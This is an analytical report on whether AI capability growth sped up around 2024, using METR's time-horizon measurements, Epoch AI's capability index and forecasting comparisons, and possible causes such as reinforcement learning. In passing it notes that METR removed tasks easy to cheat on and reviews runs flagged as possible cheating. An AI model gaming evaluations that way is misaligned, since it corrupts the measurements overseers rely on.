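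A slope fitted to only eight readings is imprecise. Suppose the doubling time had stayed at seven months and the eight models were evenly spaced. If the readings had independent errors of 0.5 doublings, a straight line through them could easily give a doubling time from 4.5 to 15 months. With errors of 0.25 doublings, the range would still be 5.5 to 9.5 months.

The paper's own checks didn't settle whether growth had sped up. When Kwa and colleagues left out their 66 shortest tasks, which take people less than a minute, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. They also tried SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems with human estimates of how long each one takes. The doubling time was shorter there than on METR's tasks, but they suspected that the estimates were too low for the easier problems. That would make the horizons of earlier, weaker models too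 short and exaggerate the growth that followed.

### What re-measurement added

METR added models to TH1 during 2025, and the overall doubling time fell from 212 days to 196. METR's January 2026 update, TH1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons for 14 of its 33 models. The table shows the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

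| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth, TH1 | Yearly growth, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6x | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 4.6x | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 10x | 17x |

Both versions show faster growth in later periods, but the change is much bigger in TH1.1. In TH1, the interval for models since 2023 overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole record, so comparing them alone gives little evidence of a speed-up. The upper end of the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023 is just below the lower end of the TH1 interval for the whole record.

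Part of the measured speed-up comes from re-measurement. Growth since 2023 is 0.3 doublings a year above the long-run rate in TH1 and 0.9 above it in TH1.1. Almost two thirds of the speed-up since 2023 therefore appears only in TH1.1, as does about a third of the speed-up since 2024. These shares are approximate because the two versions cover slightly different sets of models.

The revisions to individual models explain the difference. Horizons are in minutes:

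| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

TH1.1 lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. For the same models and release dates, the implied doubling time between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 falls from about 147 days under TH1 to 116 under TH1.1. The revisions also removed nearly all the measured progress within 2023, which makes a break look sharper because a flat year now comes just before a period of fast growth. The second version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the first under TH1, but only 3% longer under TH1.1.

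The new estimates may well be more accurate. METR removed or changed tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on, and it considers the new set an improvement. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this explained relatively little of the change in the estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends.

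The combined record is a bigger problem for testing the shape of the trend. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for TH1.1, so the trend since 2019 combines old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones. The estimates for GPT-4, which come just after the switch, fell by 0.6 to 1.2 doublings, while GPT-5's rose by 0.6. These changes lower the middle of the record and raise the end, making it more curved. They hardly change the slope of a straight line through all the points, which is why both versions give a doubling time of 196 days. METR notes that the combined trend looks slightly less linear than the old one.

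### Is the speed-up an effect of the time scale?

The GPT-4 versions also have horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. When Nguyen and Fithian accounted for this, the horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

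Nguyen and Fithian's results are evidence that the speed-up is not an illusion. Their model also estimates each AI's ability directly, on a scale without units. After they stretched and shifted this scale to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons, the two matched almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Stretching and shifting a scale cannot make a straight trend curve, so the estimated abilities must speed up in much the same way as METR's horizons.

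However, the abilities and the horizons come from the same tasks, so if those tasks favour recent models, both would show a false acceleration.

### Dating the break

METR's start dates of 2023 and 2024 are just calendar years. Several other analyses have estimated the date of the break from the data.

One analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, fitted a straight line and a line with one break to the logarithms of the record-setting horizons. The broken line had the better BIC. To see whether a few models were responsible for this result, the author removed a random 20% of the points several thousand times and refitted both lines. The broken line still did better, and the median break date was 2024.31, or late April 2024. The middle 90% of the dates ran from 2023.00 to 2024.36.

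That range is very lopsided. A quarter of the refits put the break before late February 2024, some by more than a year, but the 75th and 95th percentiles both fall in May, only days apart. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 (2024.36). The estimates probably cluster around that date because the best-fitting date for a change in slope often falls on a data point. If so, this one model strongly influences the result.

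The range also understates the uncertainty because the refits share most of their data. When each refit drops a fifth of the data, the standard correction for well-behaved estimates is to double the spread. Break dates are not well behaved, so doubling is only a rough guide here.

A second LessWrong analysis found a break in March 2024 for the usual 50% horizons and in April 2024 for 80% horizons. The two dates are not independent, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. In the same analysis, a log-quadratic curve fitted much better than a straight line, but the broken line scored slightly better than both on the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC is similar to the BIC but adds a fixed 2 points for each extra parameter. With 17 readings the BIC would add 2.8, so the AIC penalises a break less.

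The kink and the quadratic both outperform the straight line, which is good evidence that growth sped up. It is much weaker evidence for a sudden break, because the two curves are hard to tell apart with so few AI models.

Epoch AI puts the break later, in October 2024, and says the acceleration seems to correspond with the arrival of reasoning models that year.

### Why the dates disagree

A six-month difference is not surprising, because a small shift in either the old or the new trend line can move their crossing point by months. Suppose the pace rises from 1.9 doublings a year, the TH1.1 rate for the whole record, to 4.1, the rate for models since 2024. If the old line is off by half a doubling, the crossing point moves by almost three months. If the pace rises only to 2.8 doublings a year, the rate since 2023, the same error moves it by more than six months. METR's revisions to GPT-4's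 time horizon were larger than half a doubling.

The crossing point also helps explain how a break could come before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Suppose o1-preview brought a sudden jump of one doubling and also raised the growth rate, again from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings a year. A kinked line has no jump, so it must steepen early to reach the higher level. The new line, extended backwards, crosses the old one in April 2024, about five months before the jump. This is close to the dates in both forum analyses, even though nothing happened in April in this example.

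However, several models without reasoning training also lie on the faster trend, according to the first forum analysis. If their horizons are accurate, growth had already sped up before o1-preview, so a jump in September cannot fully explain the change.

Gradual acceleration would also produce a break date in 2024. When readings are evenly spaced, the best-fitting single kink for a quadratic curve is in the middle of the record. METR's TH1.1 readings in the January release run from March 2023 to November 2025, with a midpoint of July 2024. The three older models complicate this calculation, but the expected date is still roughly 2024.

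New data could help distinguish a real break from smooth acceleration. As more AI models come out, the estimated break date should settle down if the break was real, but keep moving later if growth is accelerating smoothly, by about six months for every extra year of evenly spaced readings. Comparing the existing estimates does not test this, because they differ in their methods as well as in the AI models they include.

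### A milder reading from August 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a smaller change when GPT-5 came out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which makes progress in 2025 around 50% faster than the historical rate. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce much faster progress than this.

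He also suggested that the increase might be a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and that growth had since been closer to its historical pace. In a changepoint model, this would be a jump without a lasting change of slope. He thought a plain exponential still fitted the data well, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

Greenblatt used TH1, and his conclusion about growth since o3 depended heavily on it. The table gives the doubling time in days implied by pairs of models under each version.

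| From | To | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 204 | 137 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 102 | 188 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 137 | 158 |

Under TH1, growth returned to its historical pace after o3 and then sped up sharply. Under TH1.1, it was fairly fast at first and then slowed. Over the whole seven months, the two versions roughly agree. Changes of pace over a few months, and bumps that depend on one or two models, are therefore too uncertain to interpret.

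From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, time horizons doubled every 137 or 158 days, faster than the long-run rate but slower than the 89-day doubling time METR found for all TH1.1 models since 2024. This fits Greenblatt's idea of a bump reasonably well. The next record-setter, Claude Opus 4.6, did not fit as well, because its horizon of about 12 hours brought the doubling time since o3 down to about 115 days.

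### Measurements in 2026

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its public chart in February 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day.

In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the success curves. This is probably why its data file now gives a slightly shorter horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses the file as of October 2026, lists the horizon as about 4.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours in January.

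The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* summarised TH1.1 as showing growth of about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 shows no sign of that slowdown yet. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is equivalent to growth of about 10x a year.

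The individual readings are consistent with that rate. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings. Since at most 12 months passed between Claude Opus 4.5 and the update, each doubling took four months or less on average.

The new doubling time of 110 days lies between the TH1.1 figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which suggests that the fast pace has continued without a clear further increase. A single break in 2024 would predict this, but a gently accelerating curve could also produce it, given the noise and the change of tasks. Press reports can make the new figure look like a small further acceleration because they say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the TH1.1 rate for models since 2023.

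The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend in time horizons describes tasks with a clear, checkable result, and progress on other kinds of work may follow a different pattern.

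### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The TH1.1 tasks go up to only about 30 hours, and few of them are long. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a handful of failures determine the 50% point.

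The long tasks added in TH1.1 reduced the uncertainty at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose again to 5.5 times, based on the interval that Cotra reported. That interval is compatible with both no acceleration and a very large one. If the model's horizon was at the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time since o3 was about 212 days, the same as the original long-run rate. If it was at the top, 66 hours, the doubling time was about 59 days.

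Telling a break from a smooth curve requires a longer record, but the newest measurements are now the least precise. A time horizon measured with an error of 0.9 doublings provides less than a third as much evidence about the trend's shape as one measured with an error of 0.5.

Noise can also create a false acceleration when analysts keep only record-setting models. Suppose three models have the same true horizon. The highest of their three readings will usually be too high. If the errors are independent, it will exceed the truth by about 16% on average with errors of 0.25 doublings, and by about 70% with errors of 0.9 doublings. As measurements become noisier, the records drift further above the true trend. METR's errors are partly shared between models, which makes this effect smaller.

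The list of models also has gaps. METR names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and warns against treating its reports as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR runs each task six times, and people review the runs that software or manual checks flag as possible cheating. If METR skips a record-setting model, the next record will appear in the data to come after a longer pause and with a larger jump.

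### The cost of changing the tasks

People would need days or weeks to complete longer tasks, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long they take. If those estimates were twice the true times, they could overstate the newest horizons by about one doubling. That error would be roughly eight times the typical gap between a kink and a quadratic in the earlier four-year example.

The relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is could also change. Nguyen and Fithian found it close to linear on a logarithmic scale for tasks longer than 30 minutes, but see no reason to assume this will continue beyond a day. If it doesn't, horizons could rise sharply or stall even if the pace of improvement stays the same, and either could look like a new break in the trend.

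The average pace is less sensitive to errors in human task times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47% but barely change the doubling time.

The best safeguard is to test old models on the new tasks, so that the whole trend comes from one set of measurements. METR did this for some models in January, but others were no longer publicly available. It had tested two of these, o1-preview and an early GPT-4 version, on the new tasks with its old software before OpenAI withdrew them. The earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. As more models become unavailable, analysts will increasingly have to join measurements from different sets of tasks.

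## A forecasting test on four capability measures

The ECI, like METR's time horizons, began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI found the change by fitting a kinked line. It later tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted new models' performance on the ECI and three other measures. Giving reasoning models their own trend line produced the best forecasts, but several smooth curves did almost as well.

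### A kink in April 2024

Epoch AI fitted the kinked line to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error. It then resampled the data and repeated the search to get the intervals below.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
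| Speed-up | 1.85x | 1.3x to 3.1x |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the date covers 17 months, yet it ends about three weeks before the first public reasoning models came out.

The evidence for a kink over a straight line is only moderate. The kink's BIC was 3.4 points lower, which Epoch AI converts to a Bayes factor of 5.7, and the kink had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resamples. Epoch AI left the comparison with a smooth curve for later. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 scores has a BIC of 48.6, between the kink's 47.0 and the straight line's 50.4. Kass and Raftery would call the 1.6-point difference between the kink and the quadratic barely worth mentioning.

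Such searches also raise false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a similar search on artificial data in which progress never sped up. The search reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

The slope of 8.3 points a year averages two very different periods. The record rose from 104.0 to 118.6 between December 2021 and March 2022, then took almost two years to reach 126.6. The first few scores are very uncertain because few benchmarks cover models that old. The confidence interval for Gopher, the first model in the series, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

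### Separate lines for reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI instead described the same acceleration with two lines, one fitted to the record-setting reasoning models and the other to the record-setters among all other models. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6.

On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were released, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other line, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other line in early February 2024. As with time horizons, a jump in September could therefore help to explain why the break in the kinked fit comes before any reasoning model existed.

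But models without reasoning training had sped up too. Their highest score barely moved from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then rose by 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year and a year of growth almost as fast as the reasoning trend. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in each direction, so the flat year may be partly noise. If the flat year is real, a break in early 2024 describes these models better than a single line does.

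Epoch AI's classification hides how non-reasoning models progressed after GPT-4.5. Up to that model, Epoch AI counted seven named models as reasoning models and the rest as non-reasoning, but it counted every later model as a reasoning model. This includes Kimi K2, from July 2025, even though its developer released a separate "Thinking" version four months later. Kimi K2's score of 140.6 would have set a record for non-reasoning models, about 3 points above their extended trend line.

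### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared how well these descriptions forecast four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 time horizons, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the study.

The mathematics index combines results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena collection. Epoch AI used a formula like the ECI's, with a difficulty and a slope for each question instead of each benchmark. It then scaled the results to match the ECI.

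The fourth measure comes from version 2 of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one task, a model has to write a program that learns to recognise a shape from a cloud of points, many of them noise. According to *WeirdML*, the benchmark's page, the model can submit code five times, and each program has two minutes to run on a modest graphics processor. After each of the first four attempts, the model receives the program's output and its accuracy, and the best of the five attempts counts. Epoch AI adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and for tasks where a perfect score is impossible.

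For each measure, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that beat every earlier release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on straight lines drawn between the records

It fitted eight curves to each version. For time horizons, "pace" in the table means doublings per year, because the data are logarithms.

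| Curve | What it allows | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | A constant pace | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | No break or one kink, whichever has the lower BIC | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | A pace that rises less and less each year | 3 |
| Quadratic | A pace that rises by the same amount each year | 3 |
| Power law | A pace that rises as a power of time | 4 |
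| Exponential | A pace that rises in ever larger steps | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | A pace that becomes infinite at a finite date | 3 |

Epoch AI scored the curves with the moving-cutoff test described earlier, starting from at least four or five readings. It measured errors for the next reading and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance so that it couldn't pick whichever period favoured a particular curve.

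### Which curves predicted best

The reasoning split gave the best forecasts overall for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI says these broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

Several accelerating curves also did well on each of the three measures that sped up, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. To decide which curves were close to the best, it left out one model at a time (or, for daily data, a tenth of the record) and recalculated the ranking. A curve counted as close if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. This is a low bar, because with 20 or fewer models a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial. Epoch AI presents the method as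 a rough guide rather than a formal test.

A short record also makes some curves risky to extrapolate. With only five readings, a little noise can make a hyperbolic curve shoot towards infinity within the six-month forecast period. One such forecast can greatly increase the curve's average error, even if its other forecasts are good. A poor score for the hyperbolic curve is therefore weak evidence against gentle hyperbolic growth.

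### A split by type, not by date

The winning trend is not quite a changepoint model. With t measured in years from 12 September 2024, its formula is

y = a + b × t + [reasoning] × (j + c × t) + noise

The bracket equals 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other. In the September 2026 ECI figures, the older pace b is about 6.4 points a year, the jump j is 4.7 points, and the extra pace c is 7.8 points a year.

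In a changepoint model, the bracket would depend on the date, so every model released after the break would belong to the new regime. The split allows both trends to continue at the same time, so a non-reasoning model released in 2025 still belongs on the slower line.

The difference nearly disappears if an analyst keeps only record-setting models. After o1-mini set an ECI record in September 2024, no non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's list held the overall record again. In those data, separating reasoning from non-reasoning models is therefore equivalent to a jump and a change of slope at a date fixed in advance. The two groups overlapped slightly more on time horizons. Under TH1, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview.

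The contest was therefore an imperfect test of breaks against smooth curves. Only the piecewise line had to estimate its own break date, and it could change slope but not jump. It also stayed straight until the BIC favoured a break, which can take several readings.

### The advantage of hindsight

Epoch AI fitted each curve without using later scores, but it chose the eight curves after seeing the whole record. By April 2026, it knew that reasoning models had become the most capable models and that progress had sped up at about the same time. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, which did not yet exist.

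This gives the split an advantage over any model that has to estimate the date of its break. In the earlier example with 60 possible months, not knowing the date weakened the evidence for a break by a factor of 10.

There is a good argument for allowing it some of this advantage. The distinction between reasoning models and others is based on how developers train and run them, not on a bend in the chart. It was public in September 2024, so a forecaster could have used it from then on without hindsight. However, Epoch AI acknowledges that the label covers several changes made within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. Someone dividing the models in late 2024 might have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

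The early forecasts are also hard to interpret. The first cutoffs for the ECI and time horizons came before o1-preview, so the reasoning line had no data yet. A line needs at least two data points to have a slope, and Epoch AI doesn't say in its description how it made forecasts with the split until then. A fairer test would start after the first two or three reasoning models, but it would have fewer forecasts to score.

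The ECI scores contain some hindsight because Epoch AI calculates them jointly from all the data, so new results can change the scores of old models. The scores used for a June 2024 cutoff were not the ones a forecaster would have had then. These revisions are usually small, but so are the differences between several of the curves.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecast progress from a September 2024 cutoff by extending a single straight line, with no split. The forecast fell only slightly short of the next year's progress. At least over one year, a simple trend fitted to a long record could do reasonably well, even though it missed the arrival of reasoning models.

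### Why WeirdML V2 did not speed up

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 gives models too few resources to show their gains. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

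A later experiment supports part of this explanation. *Agentic WeirdML* let two models explore the data, use a graphics processor and test their own code before submitting. Claude Opus 4.7's average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 87.9%, and GPT-5.5's from 84.9% to 88.3%, so the tight limits had clearly lowered both models' scores. But the experiment included no models from 2023 or 2024, so it cannot show whether the trend would have sped up under looser limits.

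A steady trend can also be fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted the scores of 10 record-setting models into the length of task each could do. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A single exponential fitted to the data doubles every 4.8 months, close to METR's pace for models since 2023. Language models estimated the human working times used in the conversion, so the absolute figures are much less reliable than METR's.

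The simplest explanation may be a lack of data. WeirdML V2 covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI notes that such a short record leaves little chance of detecting a break.

### Kinks survive a change of scale

A more basic objection is that the even spacing of points on the ECI's scale comes from the formula Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI relies on that spacing when it says that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. A different formula could fit the benchmark scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another.

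Suppose an analyst replaces each score y with a new score z = g(y), where g is a smooth function that always rises. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the gaps between them change. By the chain rule,

slope of z = g′(y) × slope of y

where g′(y) is the amount by which the new scale stretches the old one at that level. At a kink, y is the same just before and just after the break, so g′(y) is the same too. If the slope of y doubles, the slope of z also doubles, and on the same date.

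The table shows a steady trend and one whose pace doubles at year 3, before and after rescaling.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Slope just before year 3 | Slope just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady, squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 8 | 8 |
| Kinked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
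| Kinked, squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 8 | 16 |
| Kinked, square root | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Squaring the steady trend produces a curve that steepens throughout, and taking the square root makes it straight again. An analyst can likewise straighten any smooth rising trend with a suitable scale. But no smooth rescaling can remove the kink at year 3 or create one in the steady trend. A jump would also stay on its original date, though its size would change.

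Whether the ECI is rising along a straight line, a quadratic or an exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. Changing the scale doesn't move the date of a true kink, but it can move the estimated date if the analyst fits only straight segments. A kinked line fitted to the seven squared values in the fourth row puts the break at about year 3.5, half a year late. The same method would find a break in the squared steady trend, which has none. An analyst can check a break date by repeating the fit on several plausible scales or by allowing the segments to curve.

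### Could the tests have caused both breaks?

A rescaling with its own kink is a more serious problem. If a scale suddenly starts to stretch at some level, steady progress will appear to speed up when the best models pass that level. This could happen where one set of tests replaces another.

The tests behind capability indices changed around 2024. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rebuilt the ECI with four separate skills, which predicted held-out scores much better than a single-skill version. One of the four skills is answering older kinds of question, and the eight benchmarks that measure it most purely include no results for models released after mid-2024. Scores for the newest models depend on other skills, such as scientific reasoning and long tasks for AI agents. If developers were improving those skills faster than the older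 one, a single index could steepen as the mix of tests changed, even if each skill kept improving at the same pace as before.

METR's measurements have a similar weakness for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Record-setting models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024. The speed-up also appears on Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale, but that scale relies on the same tasks.

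The ECI and METR's horizons rank many of the same models on similar skills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight-line formula based on capability scores alone explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. The mathematics index avoids mixing subjects, but it also joins an older test, MATH Level 5 from 2021, to newer ones, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, both from late 2024.

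WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures that uses a single set of tasks throughout, and the only one on which progress did not speed up. A measurement artefact would produce this pattern, but so would a training focus on other kinds of work, which is Epoch AI's explanation.

More testing could narrow this down, but models from different periods have few useful tests in common. In the Policy Lab's data, only 6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. Running the newest models on the old question-answering tests would fill some of the gaps but reveal little about their relative abilities, because models from 2024 and earlier already scored around 90% on most of those tests.

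## What could have caused the breaks

A suspected break is more credible if something happened at the right time to cause it. In the earlier example with 60 candidate months, expecting a break within one particular year raised the Bayes factor from 5 to 25. The increase is smaller if the analyst would accept any of several events as the cause. If four events each make a different six-month period plausible, together they cover 24 of the 60 months. Even if all six good months fall inside those periods, the Bayes factor is only 6/24 × 50 = 12.5.

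AI companies announce something important in most months, so almost any break date will fall close to a possible cause. Besides matching the date, a good explanation should predict which models speed up and how long the faster pace lasts.

### Candidates for 2024

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, but the first ones came out in September 2024, and most estimates put the break in March or April. A jump in September can make a fitted kink appear several months earlier, so the dates alone don't exclude this explanation. It is harder to reconcile with the fact that models without reasoning training also began improving faster in early 2024.

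Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could account for both groups. The model attempts problems that a computer can mark, such as writing programs that must pass tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can do this without teaching the model to reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was so good at software engineering that some observers suspected Anthropic had already used this kind of training. This explanation fits the spring and summer of 2024 better, but partly because outsiders don't know when each company started using the method.

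Reinforcement learning could have had a large effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o, from May 2024, with o3, from April 2025. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those are ECI scores, the pace before 2024 would have produced a gain of about 8 points over those 11 months, rather than 22. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that does not affect pretraining loss (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

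Reasoning models also brought the use of more computation at answering time. On several reasoning benchmarks, using 100 times as much computation per answer has raised scores from about 20% to about 80%. This possible cause has the same dating problem as reasoning models, and Epoch AI did not separate it from reinforcement learning. The two also work together, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long answer well.

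Better data improved models a great deal, but probably too gradually to cause a break. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Those are gains of about 1.5x and 1.2x a year. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models.

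OpenAI's pretraining losses are better evidence against improved pretraining data as the cause. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported them in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one change in slope to the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell slowly, by about 0.022 a year, until a break in February 2026. Such a line could miss a small change in 2024, but if better pretraining had doubled OpenAI's pace that year, the loss should have started to fall noticeably faster.

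AI assistance with research is the easiest cause to rule out for a break in 2024. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer produced stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it.

Reinforcement learning is therefore the best explanation, at first without long reasoning and then with it. That would have caused two changes a few months apart, which a model that allows only one break would merge into a single date.

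### Why reinforcement learning predicts a temporary speed-up

A developer that starts with very little reinforcement learning can multiply it quickly at low cost. Suppose total training compute grows 5x a year, and reinforcement learning starts at 0.5% of the total and grows 50x a year. Its share rises to 5% after one year and 50% after two. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth has to slow to about 5x a year, the same as total compute.

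Suppose also that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 6 points to a capability index, and that everything else adds 6 points a year.

| | Yearly growth in reinforcement learning | Points a year from reinforcement learning | Total points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | – | 0 | 6 |
| First two years | 50x | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| Afterwards | 5x | 4.2 | 10.2 |

The fast regime ends after two years, though the pace does not fall all the way back to 6. Computation at answering time has a similar limit, because each increase makes answers more expensive.

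Returns from reinforcement learning may be lower than enthusiasts hoped. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced very large jumps. He had earlier seen good arguments for expecting time horizons of about eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

### Why AI-driven research could keep accelerating

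If AI speeds up its own development, each improvement helps produce the next. Suppose every 15 points on a capability index make research 25% faster. Each 15-point step then takes 1/1.25 = 80% as long as the one before. This is the earlier rule for hyperbolic growth, with f = 20%. If the first step takes a year, infinitely many steps fit into five years.

The calculation assumes that every step needs the same amount of research. If each step needs 25% more than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas, the added difficulty cancels the speedup from AI and progress continues at a steady pace. If each needs 10% more, a step takes 1.1/1.25 = 88% as long as the previous one, and growth is still hyperbolic. AI-driven acceleration continues only while AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

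### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a newer break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

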